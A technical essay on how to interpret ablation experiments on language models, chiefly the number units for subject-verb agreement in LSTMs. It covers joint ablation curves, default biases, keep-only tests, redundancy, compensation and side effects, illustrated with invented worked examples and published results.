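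A number unit can store the subject's number only if a second unit holds the number unit's forget gate open and its input gate closed between subject and verb. Silencing either unit therefore loses the number.

### Why k at chance does not count the units

Accuracy can reach chance at a k larger or smaller than the number of units that take part in the long-range mechanism, although Lakretz and colleagues present the top-k study as a way to determine that number.

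In an invented example, a network has three relevant units, A, B and C. Its margin is the raw score of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one, so the network chooses correctly when the margin is above zero. Units A and B together add 1.2 to the margin, but only if both work. Unit C adds 0.8 whether or not A and B work. Differences between sentences add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.

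| Units silenced | Mean margin | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.0 | 97.7 |
| C | 1.2 | 88.5 |
| A, B or both | 0.8 | 78.8 |
| A and C, or B and C | 0 | 50.0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 50.0 |

The single-unit search ranks A and B above C, so the joint-ablation curve runs 97.7%, 78.8%, 78.8%, 50% for k = 0 to 3. It reaches chance at k = 3, although silencing only A and C would have been enough, so the top-k set is not always the smallest set that brings accuracy to chance. The curve is flat from k = 1 to k = 2 because silencing A already makes B useless, not because B is irrelevant. Without unit C, the curve would reach chance at k = 1, even though performance would depend on both A and B.

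Removing more components can restore a prediction that removing fewer had changed. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) removed components of four transformers in order of their contribution to the predicted word, testing the prediction after each removal. Such reversals occurred on 11% to 28% of predictions, depending on the model. A curve averaged over sentences can hide them.

### A model of the fall below chance

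Accuracy far below 50% means that something pushes the network towards the wrong verb form. Lakretz and colleagues attribute the fall on PS to a default bias towards the singular. A small model with invented numbers shows how this could work. For sentences with a plural subject, the margin is

margin = c₁ + c₂ + c₃ − b + noise

where c₁ = 1.5, c₂ = 0.8 and c₃ = 0.4 are the contributions of three uni-polar plural units, b = 1 is the bias towards the singular, and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Accuracy is the probability that the margin is above zero. On singular sentences the three units output zero, so the margin is b plus noise, and silencing them changes nothing. The last two columns show plural accuracy for a network with no bias and for one with an equally strong bias towards the plural.

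| k | Mean plural margin | Plural accuracy, % | Singular accuracy, % | Plural accuracy if b = 0, % | Plural accuracy if b = −1, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 95.5 | 84.1 | 99.7 | over 99.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 57.9 | 84.1 | 88.5 | 98.6 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 27.4 | 84.1 | 65.5 | 91.9 |
| 3 | −1.0 | 15.9 | 84.1 | 50.0 | 84.1 |

The k at which accuracy reaches chance depends on any bias toward singular or plural, as well as on the units. All three versions have the same units with the same contributions, but plural accuracy crosses 50% between k = 1 and k = 2 with a singular bias, reaches 50% at k = 3 with no bias, and never reaches 50% with a plural bias.

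The model also shows why joint ablation can seem to do more damage than the single ablations combined. With b = 1, silencing the units one at a time lowers plural accuracy by 37.6, 13.9 and 5.2 points, or about 57 in total, while silencing them together lowers it by about 80. The units do not interact, however. Each adds a fixed amount to the margin, so the single losses in margin add up to 2.7, the same as the joint loss. Accuracy behaves differently because it depends on how close the margins are to zero. In the intact network, most are far enough above zero that losing a small contribution changes few answers. Once the largest contribution is gone, many are close to zero, and the same small loss changes many more answers.

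A joint drop in accuracy larger than the sum of the separate drops therefore does not prove that units interact. In the released Italian network, silencing the four main units one at a time lowers accuracy on PS by a total of about 42 points. If the noise is normal, an accuracy of 94% corresponds to a mean margin of 1.55 standard deviations, and the 75% without unit 815 corresponds to 0.67, so unit 815 contributes about 0.88. Unit 860 contributes about 0.67, based on its estimated drop. If these contributions add, silencing both units should bring the margin to zero and accuracy to 50%. Silencing the other two main units as well should lower accuracy to about 25% at k = 4. If silencing each of the next six units alone lowered accuracy by one point, accuracy at k = 10 would be about 12%.

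These predictions are close to the averages for the 20 networks at k = 2 and k = 10. The calculation is rough and compares one network with an average over many, but simple addition could account for the whole curve.

### Default bias, attractor or replacement value

On PS, a singular default is not the only possible cause of a fall below chance. The attractor is also singular, and the short-range number units, which follow the latest noun, would push the verb the same way. Suppose that the ablation has removed all information about the subject, that the attractor's pull is a, and that the bias towards the singular is b. The mean margins for the correct verb form would then be:

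- SS: a + b
- SP: −a + b
- PS: −a − b
- PP: a − b

A strong default would lower accuracy on PS and PP, whereas a strong attractor would lower it on PS and SP. Half the difference between the SP and PS margins gives b. Lakretz and colleagues plotted only SP and PS. Accuracy was higher on SP in all 20 networks, as we would expect from a singular default. However, they probably ranked the units by their effect on PS, so accuracy on SP was less likely to fall. Running the same ablations on PP sentences would be a better test.

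The replacement value also affects which number appears to be the default. In the worked model, setting the three plural units to zero gives them their normal values for a singular subject. If the experimenter instead fixes each unit at its average over equal numbers of singular and plural sentences, the three units together contribute 1.35 in every sentence. Subtracting b leaves 0.35 in favour of the plural, so plural accuracy is 64% and singular accuracy is 36%. The same network now appears to have a plural default. A report of a default bias therefore needs to include the replacement value.

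### Evidence for a singular default in English

Contextual decomposition, a different method, also suggests a singular default. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019) applied it to the English Gulordava network in *Analysing Neural Language Models*. It splits every stored value and output into a part that comes from chosen words and a part that comes from everything else, then tracks both parts through the sentence. The output layer only multiplies and adds, so the verb scores split in the same way.

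The method can also isolate the contribution of the bias terms b in the LSTM's gates and candidates, which are the same for every sentence. The words still affect this contribution, but only by opening and closing gates. The table shows accuracy in percent when only part of each verb's score is counted.

| Task and condition | Intact network | Subject only | Constants only | Without constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
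| Simple, S | 100 | 73.3 | 97.3 | 69.7 |
| Simple, P | 100 | 100 | 32.7 | 100 |
| nounPP, SS | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 72.7 |
| nounPP, SP | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 |
| nounPP, PS | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |
| nounPP, PP | 99.0 | 100 | 7.0 | 99.8 |

In nounPP, the constants alone favour the singular verb almost every time. Without them, the network favours the plural. The subject alone is enough to predict a plural verb, but in the Simple task it yields the right singular verb in only 73.3% of sentences. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the network predicts a singular verb by default and a plural one only with evidence from the subject. They got similar results with a second English language model.

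The direction of the default is more certain than its strength. Each gate applies a nonlinear function to a sum, so there is no single correct way to share its output among the terms. Jumelet and colleagues averaged over every possible order of adding the terms. An earlier version of their calculation always added the constants first. In that version, the constants alone still favoured the singular, but accuracy on SP without the constants was 14.3% instead of 60.5%, and accuracy on singular Simple sentences with the subject alone was 100% instead of 73.3%.

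Word frequency, by contrast, seems to favour the plural, as Lakretz and colleagues suggested in 2019. Jumelet and colleagues confirmed that the plural forms of the test verbs were more than five times as frequent as the singular forms in the training text. The output layer's constants, which add a fixed amount to each word's score, also favour the plural on average. Leaving them out lowers the constants-only accuracy on plural Simple sentences from 32.7% to 7.7%. The network thus has a plural bias in its output layer and a stronger singular bias in its LSTM layers.

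The English ablation results show no strong default in either direction. With the singular unit 988 silenced, the network chose the singular verb in 54% of nounPP's SP sentences. With the plural unit 776 silenced, it chose the singular in 52% of the PS sentences. If each unit is close to zero for the number it does not encode, both long-range units were nearly silent in both tests. When an adverb followed the attractor, the figures were 54% and 36%. The short-range units were still working, so these results do not rule out the default that Jumelet and colleagues found. But they give little reason to expect the Italian curve in English.

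Frequency does not reliably predict the default. Jumelet and colleagues found a masculine default for English pronouns, where "he" was nearly four times as frequent as "she". For verb number, however, the default was the rarer form.

### Keep-only tests

To find out whether a set of units is enough, the experimenter ablates everything except that set. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) scores the result with a measure called faithfulness:

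faithfulness = (m_kept − m_none) / (m_intact − m_none)

Here m is the performance measure, such as the mean margin, and m_none is its value with everything ablated. A set that fully preserves the behaviour scores 1. A companion measure, completeness, is how much of the behaviour remains after removing the set, ideally 0.

In the worked model with b = 1, keeping only the largest plural unit gives a margin of 0.5, compared with 1.7 for the intact network and −1 with all three units silenced. This is a faithfulness of 1.5/2.7, or 0.56. Removing only that unit leaves a margin of 0.2, for a faithfulness of 1.2/2.7, or 0.44. The two scores sum to 1 because the units' contributions are additive. With an AND gate, both scores could be zero, since the unit would be necessary but not sufficient.

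A default bias can make a keep-only test look successful even when nothing has been kept. The worked model still gets 84.1% of singular sentences right with all three units silenced. The experimenter therefore has to report accuracy with nothing kept, separately for singular and plural subjects.

In the Gulordava networks, the experimenter also has to keep the first layer, because the main number units are all in the second layer, which receives the words only through the first. If every first-layer unit were fixed at zero, the second layer would receive the same input for every sentence. The network would then give "greet" and "greets" the same scores after "the boys near the car" as after "the boy near the car", and accuracy over matched singular and plural sentences would be exactly 50%, whichever second-layer units the experimenter kept.

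Even with the first layer intact, the replacement value for the rest of the second layer matters. Setting those units to zero also turns off unit 1150, which may prevent the number units from holding their values. Replacing each unit's activation with its mean at that word position preserves unit 1150's usual rise and fall, because all nounPP sentences have the same structure. As *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* explains, mean ablation removes information that varies across the test sentences and preserves what is constant. The keep-only test with zeros therefore shows whether the chosen units can work without the rest of their layer, while the test with position means shows whether they carry enough information about the subject's number when the other units behave as they do in an average sentence.

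Oskin measured how much this choice can matter in a transformer with 46,080 components, testing next-word predictions in general, not just agreement. For each prediction, Oskin used an attribution method to select the components that contributed most, then either removed them or kept only them. The table gives the percentage of predictions that changed after removal and the percentage that stayed the same when only the selected components remained.

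| Replacement value | Changed after removal, % | Survived with only the selected set, % |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 81 | 33 |
| Mean | 74 | 5 |
| Resampled | 75 | 3 |

The removal results differ by at most 7 points, but the keep-only results differ by 30. Oskin explains that most of the output of this transformer's components opposes the predicted word. Setting every component outside a selected set to zero removes this opposition, which can partly explain why the set appears sufficient. The balance between supporting and opposing units may be different in an LSTM, but a keep-only test there also replaces hundreds of units at once, so a result with a single replacement value is weak evidence that a set is sufficient.

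Ranking components by their individual contribution is also a poor way to find a sufficient set. In the same transformer, Oskin searched for small sets of components that could produce the prediction when every other component at that word was set to zero. The search succeeded for 115 of 150 predictions, and the median set had eight components. Keeping the eight largest contributors instead reproduced only 7% of these predictions, and keeping eight random components reproduced none. The sufficient sets were also not unique. Searches from two starting points found sets with a Jaccard overlap of 0.31, and about a fifth of the pairs shared no components.

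Enlarging the set until the prediction survives is an unreliable alternative, because survival may not rise steadily with set size. When Oskin kept increasingly large sets in Llama-3.2 1B, the shares of predictions that survived were 12%, 12%, 0% and 38%. A useful check is to keep many more components and confirm that performance improves overall. In Oskin's own model, going from no components to 2,048 raised the share of surviving predictions by 63 percentage points.

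### What to measure alongside the curve

An experimenter who publishes a joint-ablation curve should also report:

- The mean and standard deviation of the margin at each k. In the worked model, doubling the noise would lower plural accuracy from 95.5% to 80.2% without changing the mean margin at all. The raw score of the correct verb is not a substitute, because an ablation can raise or lower the scores of both forms together. In GPT-2, Oskin found that the raw score and the margin disagreed in up to 45% of cases about whether a removal had helped or harmed the prediction.
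- Results for SS, SP, PS and PP separately, at every k. Averaging them can hide a default bias.
- Random groups of the same size, from the same layer and with the same kind of replacement value. In Oskin's transformer, removing up to 128 random components changed at most 5% of predictions, while removing the 128 top-ranked ones changed nearly all of them.
- Accuracy on the easy tasks, such as Simple and Adv. If the network still gets "the boys greet" right but fails on "the boys near the car greet", it can still detect the subject's number and choose a matching verb, so the ablation has probably damaged storage. If it fails on both, the problem may be more general.
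- Perplexity on ordinary text, before and after the ablation. Losing number information should raise it only slightly. Suppose that one word in 25 is a verb whose form depends on the subject's number, and that the ablation lowers the share of probability on the correct form from 95% to 50%. The average loss then rises by ln(0.95/0.50)/25, or about 0.026, which raises perplexity by 2.6%. A rise of 30% would mean that the silenced units do much more than track number, or that the replacement values have disrupted the network as a whole.

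## Redundancy, compensation and side effects

Ablation can give a misleading estimate of a unit's importance even when the sentences are well chosen, the replacement value is neutral and sampling error is negligible. Another unit may do the same job, so removing either one alone changes nothing. Other units may counteract the removed unit, and if their counteracting effect disappears when it is removed, the unit looks less important than it was. Or the removed unit may support units that do quite different jobs, and their failure then adds to its score.

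### A network with a backup

If several units carry the same information, silencing any one of them has little effect. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, warn that an experimenter may then wrongly conclude that the information hardly matters. In a hypothetical network, units A and B both store the subject's number, and either is enough for the task, while unit C adds a little to accuracy whatever the other two do. Silencing one unit at a time would make C look more important than A or B.

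| Units silenced | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| none, A or B | 95 |
| C, A and C, or B and C | 93 |
| A and B | 52 |
| A, B and C | 50 |

The single-unit search ranks C first, with a loss of 2 points. Ablating A or B alone causes no loss, the same as ablating a unit that has nothing to do with number. If the network has 1,300 units and the other 1,297 are irrelevant, the remaining nine places in the top ten are filled at random from 1,299 tied units, and the chance that both A and B are included is about 1 in 23,000. The joint-ablation curve would almost certainly stay at 93% up to k = 10, and the experimenter would conclude that the network stores number in a distributed way.

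Ranking units by their effect on the margin instead of on accuracy would identify some of these backups. If second-layer units A and B each add 4 to a margin of 8, silencing either one halves the margin, so both rank at the top.

This would not help if A and B were first-layer units driving the same second-layer unit. Suppose each adds 3 to the input of the tanh function that computes that unit's candidate. Together they bring the candidate to tanh(6), or 0.99999, and either one alone brings it to tanh(3), or 0.995, so silencing one changes the stored value by half a percent. All the units that Lakretz and colleagues located in the English network are in the second layer, and this kind of backup is one possible reason they found none in the first.

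A unit may have a backup if its value clearly follows the subject's number but its ablation score is close to zero. It may also simply be useless, and only ablating it together with other units can distinguish the two cases.

### Searches that can find the backup

Ranking the units again after each removal improves on a fixed ranking. The experimenter silences the unit whose removal does the most damage, tests each of the remaining 1,299 with that unit still silent, silences the most damaging of those, and so on. Finding ten units this way takes 1,300 + 1,299 + … + 1,291 = 12,955 runs.

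This greedy search works well if the first unit of a group has some effect of its own. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), Zhou, Sun and colleagues applied it to AlexNet, an image network they had trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. For each kind of place, they repeatedly removed the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on it. Removing five units this way lowered that accuracy by about 28% on average and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%, while removing random units made almost no difference.

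In the invented network, the greedy search fails at its first step by picking C, because silencing either A or B has no effect while the other still works. A and B still score zero at the second step. If silencing A alone had caused a 3-point drop, the search would have picked A first and B next.

Testing pairs of units identifies A and B, because silencing them together lowers the score by 43 points and silencing any other pair lowers it by at most 2. Testing every pair would take far too long, but the experimenter can first pick, say, 50 candidates whose values follow the subject's number. Testing the 1,225 pairs they form takes less time than the single-unit search. Finding a backup with three members would require testing triples, and 50 candidates form 19,600 of them.

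Another solution is to average each unit's effect over many groups, using Shapley values from game theory. The experimenter silences the units one after another until all are silent. A unit's Shapley value is the drop in accuracy when it is silenced, averaged over all possible orders. In half of the orders, B is silenced before A, and silencing A then lowers accuracy by 43 points. In the other half, silencing A has no effect, so A's value is 21.5 points. By the same reasoning, B's value is also 21.5 points and C's is 2. The three values add up to 45 points, the total drop from 95% to 50%.

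There are too many orders of 1,300 units to test them all, but an experimenter can silence random groups and compare the average accuracy with A silent and with A working. The result depends on the size of the groups. If each unit is silent with probability p, then B is silent in a fraction p of the runs, and A's average effect is 43p points. This effect is 21.5 points for p = 0.5 but only 0.43 for p = 0.01, which puts A below C again. A overtakes C only when p exceeds 2/43, or about 4.7%, which means silencing about 60 of the 1,300 units at once. Silencing that many units may severely disrupt the network for other reasons. Drawing the groups from the 50 candidates avoids this problem, because silencing half of the candidates removes only 25 units.

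In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) silenced random groups of attention heads to find the important ones in transformers. They fitted a regression that predicts accuracy from which heads are silenced and favours solutions in which most heads have no effect. This took up to 50 times fewer runs than a greedy search. But the method assumes that the effects of the important heads roughly add up, and it treats interactions between heads as noise. For a pair like A and B, the entire effect comes from the interaction. The regression can assign only about 43p points to each, so whether it finds them depends on group size.

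### Redundancy in easy English agreement

The English network appears to contain real redundancy. No single ablation impaired the easiest tasks (Simple, Adv and 2Adv), but Lakretz and colleagues found that silencing the ten short-range units together did. A ranking by single-unit accuracy could hardly have found these ten, because ablating units one at a time produced almost no differences in accuracy on these tasks.

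Lakretz and colleagues did not publish the size of the drop, and two or three of the ten units might account for all of it. Ablating every non-empty subset of the ten would test this. It would take 1,023 runs, fewer than the single-unit search, and would also give exact Shapley values for all ten units with the rest of the network intact.

Units that help in one task may hurt performance in another. Lakretz and colleagues noticed that the two long-range units almost always encoded the correct number, even in sentences where the network chose the wrong verb. They suspect interference from the short-range units, which by then have switched to the number of the attractor. If so, silencing the short-range units should lower accuracy on "the boys greet" and raise it on "the boys near the car greet". Average accuracy over both kinds of sentence could then show no effect.

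### Compensation

Removing a component from a transformer often changes the model's behaviour less than the component's contribution would suggest, because later components change their output and make up for part of the loss. This effect is known as self-repair, and Ahmad and colleagues trace it through several earlier studies. In GPT-2 small, Wang and others found "backup" attention heads that took over when the usual ones were removed. McGrath and others found whole layers compensating in a larger model and named this the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda, in the most systematic of these studies, concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

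Ahmad and colleagues argued in October 2026 that much of the compensation is not a reaction to damage. In each of their four models, they identified one or two neurons that carried between 53% and 57% of the effect on the true-or-false verdict. They then measured what other parts of the network contributed as they weakened and finally reversed the signal in those neurons. Of the 81 parts that the signal could reach, 68 responded reliably in proportion to its strength, and 52 of these opposed it, as they already did in the intact model. In Gemma, for example, one of these parts lowered the score of the correct verdict by 2.1 before any intervention and raised it by 3.9 once the signal was strongly reversed.

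Suppose a unit adds 3 to the margin and a counterweight responds by subtracting 1, so that together they add 2. Removing the unit's signal also removes the counterweight's response, so the margin falls by 2 instead of 3. The smaller drop looks like repair even though no dormant component has switched on. The drop of 2 correctly measures how much the network loses, but it understates the unit's own contribution.

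The evidence is good for the task they studied, but they tested only true-or-false verdicts at a single word position. They also examined only parts whose output weights favoured words such as "true" or "lie", so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 parts that reinforce the signal may not hold elsewhere. In a second test, on the GPT-2 small heads that Wang and others described, seven of the ten heads within reach of the intervention behaved the same way, and all seven were counterweights.

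Some of this self-repair cannot happen in the Gulordava LSTMs. A transformer usually has many layers after the ablated component, and each can respond to the ablation before the model predicts the next word. Only a linear output layer follows a second-layer LSTM unit, so no other unit can respond to its ablation at the same word. Rushing and Nanda also attributed part of self-repair to normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal values, and these LSTMs have none.

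To counteract another unit, a unit only needs to receive its output and push the verb scores in the opposite direction. Second-layer units can do this to a first-layer unit immediately and to one another from the next word onwards. A long-range number unit keeps its value for several words before the verb, which leaves plenty of time for other units to counteract it.

A variation on the ablation can detect compensation. If the experimenter zeroes a second-layer unit's column of weights to the output layer but keeps its column of recurrent weights, the unit still affects the gates of the other units in its layer, and the margin loses only the unit's direct contribution. The total loss, with both columns zeroed, equals this direct loss minus any increase, or plus any decrease, in the other units' contributions. If the direct loss is 3 and the total loss is 2, the other units have made up for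 1.

To tell a counterweight from a backup, the experimenter can repeat the test with several replacement values between the unit's singular and plural outputs. A counterweight's contribution should change steadily across that range, as Ahmad and colleagues found in transformers. The contribution of a backup that stays inactive until the main unit fails should change abruptly.

### Side effects through the gates

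The total loss can also exceed the direct loss. If the direct loss is 3 and the total loss is 4, silencing the unit has also made other units contribute less, and the extra 1 is a side effect. This happens easily in an LSTM because each unit's output reaches the gates of every unit in its layer.

Units 776 and 988 in the English network are a likely example. Lakretz and colleagues found that each inhibits the other. Both units take negative values when active and have positive connections to each other's input and forget gates, so an active unit pushes the other's gates towards zero. After a plural subject, unit 776 therefore helps keep unit 988, the singular unit, empty.

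With unit 776 silenced, unit 988 may store the singular attractor in "the boys near the car" more readily. The network would then lose its evidence for the plural and gain false evidence for the singular. This could partly explain why ablating unit 776 did about twice as much damage on PS, where the attractor is singular, as on PP, where it is plural. But the short-range units also follow the attractor, so they could produce the same difference. To separate the two explanations, the experimenter can silence unit 776 while holding unit 988 at the values it took in the intact network. If accuracy on PS recovers, some of the damage came through unit 988.

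Side effects also make it hard to distinguish a unit that carries number from one that only keeps others working. In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) compare setting a component's output to zero with swapping in its output from another prompt. Swapping should do more harm if the component carries content, while zeroing should do more harm if the computation only needs the component to be present. In GPT-2 small, three standard importance measures ranked the first layer's block of neurons between ninth and thirteenth of 24 components for recalling facts. Swapping the block's output had more than twice the effect of zeroing it, and by that measure the block ranked first.

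Swapping a number unit's output between the singular and plural versions of a sentence should reverse its signal. The same swap should have almost no effect for unit 1150, which tracks sentence structure, because the two versions have the same structure. Setting unit 1150 to zero may still harm agreement, since the unit helps control the gates of the number units. Comparing swapping with zeroing requires both singular and plural subjects, because zeroing a uni-polar unit can amount to a swap for one of the two.

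### Cutting a shared path

Ablation sometimes removes more than the component under study. Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, showed this with convolutional networks that label every position in a long sequence, such as a stretch of genome. These networks contain blocks that let each position use information from more distant ones. The blocks also include normalisation layers, which rescale values by their mean and spread along the whole sequence and so give every position a summary of the entire input. Deleting a block therefore also removes some of this normalisation, which is a second way for distant information to reach each position.

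On simulated genomes, deleting the long-range blocks from a trained network reduced accuracy by 35.1 percentage points, while training a network without them from the start reduced it by only 4.2 points. Ablation therefore overstated the blocks' contribution by a factor of 8.3, and by a factor of 16.1 on real genomes. The discrepancy depended on the type of normalisation. When Tian used types that do not pool information along the sequence at test time, the ablation figure was only 1.1 to 1.3 times the retraining figure.

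Tian recommends repeating the analysis with the shared path closed, or retraining without the component if resources allow. Retraining is of little use for a single LSTM unit, because a network trained with 649 units in a layer could store number in a different unit, and good accuracy would not show which unit the original network relied on. Closing the shared path is better suited to LSTMs, where the path is the connection from a unit to its neighbours' gates. Zeroing only the output column leaves that path open.

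### How specific the damage is

Ablating a unit may reduce agreement accuracy only because it impairs the model's performance in general. In May 2026, Li and Subramani measured how common this is in transformers. For each of six tasks, including addition and science questions, they compared the accuracy lost when they ablated that task's own set of components with the average loss when they ablated the other five tasks' sets.

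For sets of attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, ablating the set for an unrelated task did nearly as much damage as ablating the set for the task itself. The difference was 0.7 percentage points with one selection method and 5.4 with another. Sets of individual neurons were much more specific, with differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points. They were also less consistent, since only about 4% of the neurons that mattered in a typical example belonged to the set that recurred in at least half of the examples.

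An LSTM unit is a single cell, so it is more like a neuron than a block. But the transformers had between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons, whereas an LSTM with 1,300 units has to encode everything it has learned about a language in far fewer. Each unit may well serve several functions. Bair and colleagues found evidence of both specialized and shared attention heads. Removing as few as five heads cut performance on one type of task by up to 60% and largely spared the rest, while removing some "universal" heads impaired many tasks at once. A universal head would rank highly in any search that tests only one task.

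Lakretz and colleagues also searched the Italian networks for units that matter for gender agreement. To test whether number units are specific to number, an experimenter can silence the top number units and run the gender task, then silence the top gender units and run the number task. If the number units are specific, gender accuracy should stay close to that of the intact network. The two single-unit searches already produce these figures for one unit at a time.

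### Selectivity is a poor guide to importance

It is tempting to skip ablation and look for units that respond differently to singular and plural subjects. Work on image networks suggests that this is unreliable. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues scored each unit by how strongly it favours one class of image:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

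where μ_max is the unit's mean activity for its preferred class and μ_rest its mean activity for all the others. They then silenced the units and measured the damage. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In one that recognises objects, it was −0.428, so the selective units tended to matter less, mainly in the early layers.

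Zhou and colleagues replied that overall accuracy hides the effects of selective units. In their place-recognition network, silencing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. Across units, selectivity predicted the largest loss on any one class. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, accepted the relationship but put the correlation's magnitude at only about 0.22. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant. The exchange supports scoring SS, SP, PS and PP separately, and it suggests that selectivity can help choose candidates for ablation but cannot replace it.

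Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on selectivity. In one image network, they reduced average selectivity about twentyfold and lost only about 2 percentage points of accuracy. In another, a smaller reduction in selectivity improved accuracy by more than 2 points. Networks evidently do not need selective units to classify images. These results do not establish whether a network that has selective units uses them, which is what ablation tests.

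Results for language are mixed. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, cite one study in which ablating units selective for linguistic features did more damage than ablating other units, and another in which removing a well-known "sentiment neuron" from an LSTM barely affected the network's ability to detect sentiment. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers to match nested brackets. They could read the nesting depth from the networks' internal values, but removing that information had almost no effect on accuracy. Blocking the one attention link from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy by 97 points.

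A unit can also be important without being selective for number. Unit 1150 responds to sentence structure and not to number, yet the number units seem to depend on it. Leavitt and Morcos therefore advise researchers to state in advance what damage they expect and what would count against that expectation. For a number unit, researchers could predict that silencing it harms performance most in sentences where its value distinguishes singular from plural most clearly. If number is instead encoded in a pattern across many units, removing that pattern should do more damage than silencing any one unit.

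### What a dissociation can prove

Neuropsychologists faced a similar problem long before anyone ablated language models. Finding one patient who can read concrete words but not abstract ones, and another with the opposite difficulty, does not prove that the brain has separate modules for the two. The psychologist David Plaut showed this in 1995 by damaging a neural network that pronounced written words by way of their meaning. Some lesions mainly impaired concrete words and others mainly abstract ones, although the network had no separate component for either. Equivalent lesions also varied in their effects, so a striking single case might just be an extreme one.

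Units 776 and 988 form a double dissociation, since silencing one impairs agreement with plural subjects and silencing the other impairs agreement with singular ones. This one-sided damage may come from using zero as the replacement value, so it does not show that the network has separate plural and singular modules.

General damage, however, explains these results poorly. A generally impaired network should do worst on whatever was hardest before the ablation. The intact English network is less accurate on SP than on PS, yet silencing unit 776 lowers accuracy far more on PS, while silencing unit 988 lowers it far more on SP, so difficulty cannot explain both effects.

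Chance is also an unlikely explanation. Lakretz and colleagues replicated their key English findings in networks with other random starting weights and training settings, and all 20 Italian networks had units whose removal did exceptional damage. Replication matters because picking the most damaging of 1,300 lesions will always produce an extreme case, which was Plaut's worry about single patients. However, a unit that only keeps a number unit's gates at their normal values could also pass all these tests, because removing it would harm the same sentences in every network that used such an arrangement.

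## Checking that the located units carry number

To find out what a located unit does, the experimenter can record its gates as the network processes a sentence, examine its connections, and try to decode the subject's number from its stored value. The hardest test is to predict from the mechanism which new sentences the network will get wrong.

### Gates and cell, word by word

The experimenter runs the intact network on the nounPP sentences, records the unit's gates and stored value at every word, and averages them over the sentences in each condition. LSTM software usually returns only the outputs and the final stored values, so the experimenter has to recompute the gates from the weights.

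Lakretz and colleagues did this for units 776 and 988 in the English network. The table describes the plural unit, 776, in "the boys near the car".

| Word | Input gate | Forget gate | Stored value |
|---|---|---|---|
| boys | opens | near 0, clearing the cell | becomes clearly negative |
| near | still slightly open | near 1 | stays negative |
| the | near 0 | near 1 | stays negative |
| car | near 0 | near 1 | stays negative |

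The network predicts the verb right after "car", when the output gate lets the stored value through. If the subject is "boy", the plural unit's input gate stays low and the unit stores little. The input gate of the singular unit, 988, opens for "boy" and stays low for "boys". This unit also uses negative values. In both units, the value stored before the verb depends on the subject and changes little when the attractor "car" is replaced with "cars".

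The word after the subject is the one place where both units depart from the ideal pattern. The input gate should already be shut, but it closes only partway. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this delay helps with compound nouns. In "the boy scouts", the number comes from the second noun, so a gate that shut right after "boy" would store singular instead of plural. After a simple subject, the delay does little harm because another noun rarely follows immediately. One could test this explanation by running sentences with compound subjects and checking whether the units rewrite their values at the second noun.

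The delay may also strengthen the stored value. The singular unit's cell is below −1 just before the verb. A single write into an empty cell cannot produce that value, because the candidate lies between −1 and 1 and the input gate never exceeds 1. The unit must therefore build up its value over at least two words, which the half-open gate after the subject would allow.

The top units of the Italian networks show the same sequence, but the two types differ in when the input gate opens. It opens for every subject in a bi-polar unit and only for plural subjects in a uni-polar plural unit. In the released network, the second-ranked unit retains plural number less reliably than the first. Lakretz and colleagues saw the second unit's output disturbed at the article before the attractor. Italian articles mark number, so the network receives the attractor's number one word before the noun.

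### Weights to the verb forms

A number unit in the second layer should raise the scores of verbs with the right number and lower the scores of verbs with the wrong number. Its direct contribution to a word's score is its output times its weight to that word. Suppose unit 988 outputs −0.7 after a singular subject and has a weight of −0.6 to "greets" and +0.4 to "greet". It then adds 0.42 to the score of "greets" and −0.28 to the score of "greet", which widens the margin between "greets" and "greet" by 0.70.

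The weights of both English units fit this description. Across all the verbs in the test sentences, the weights to singular forms cluster separately from the weights to plural forms, with the signs that negative storage requires. Two arbitrarily chosen units, 651 and 1300, do not show this separation.

The ten short-range units also have separated weights, which Lakretz and colleagues used to help find them, so passing this check does not make a unit long-range. A unit that fails may still be relevant, since it can affect the verb entirely through other units' gates.

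For the Italian networks, the team multiplied each weight by the unit's average output just before the verb, so that large weights from nearly inactive units would count for little. Of the ten top-ranked units for PS in the released network, only the first four clearly separated singular from plural verbs. These are the same four that stood out when ablated individually. Averaged over all 20 networks, the separation shrank steadily down the ranking.

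The agreement between weights and ablation is reassuring but partly expected, since silencing a second-layer unit removes exactly its direct contribution through those weights. The experimenter needs to check both the weights and the gates, as the third-ranked unit shows. Its weights separate the two verb forms, but its recorded activity shows no clear long-range storage. The recording used nested sentences, which are harder than nounPP, so the unit may store number better in simpler ones.

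### Reading the subject's number at later words

A third check tests whether a classifier can read the subject's number from the network's stored values, and for how long. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the English network's activity at the subject, then applied it unchanged to the activity at every other word. They scored it by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen plural-subject sentence above a singular-subject one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the classifier always gets the order backwards.

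A classifier that used only unit 776 or only unit 988 kept a high AUC up to the verb. One that used all the other units in the network worked for several words, up to the article before the attractor, but its AUC fell to about 0 at the attractor.

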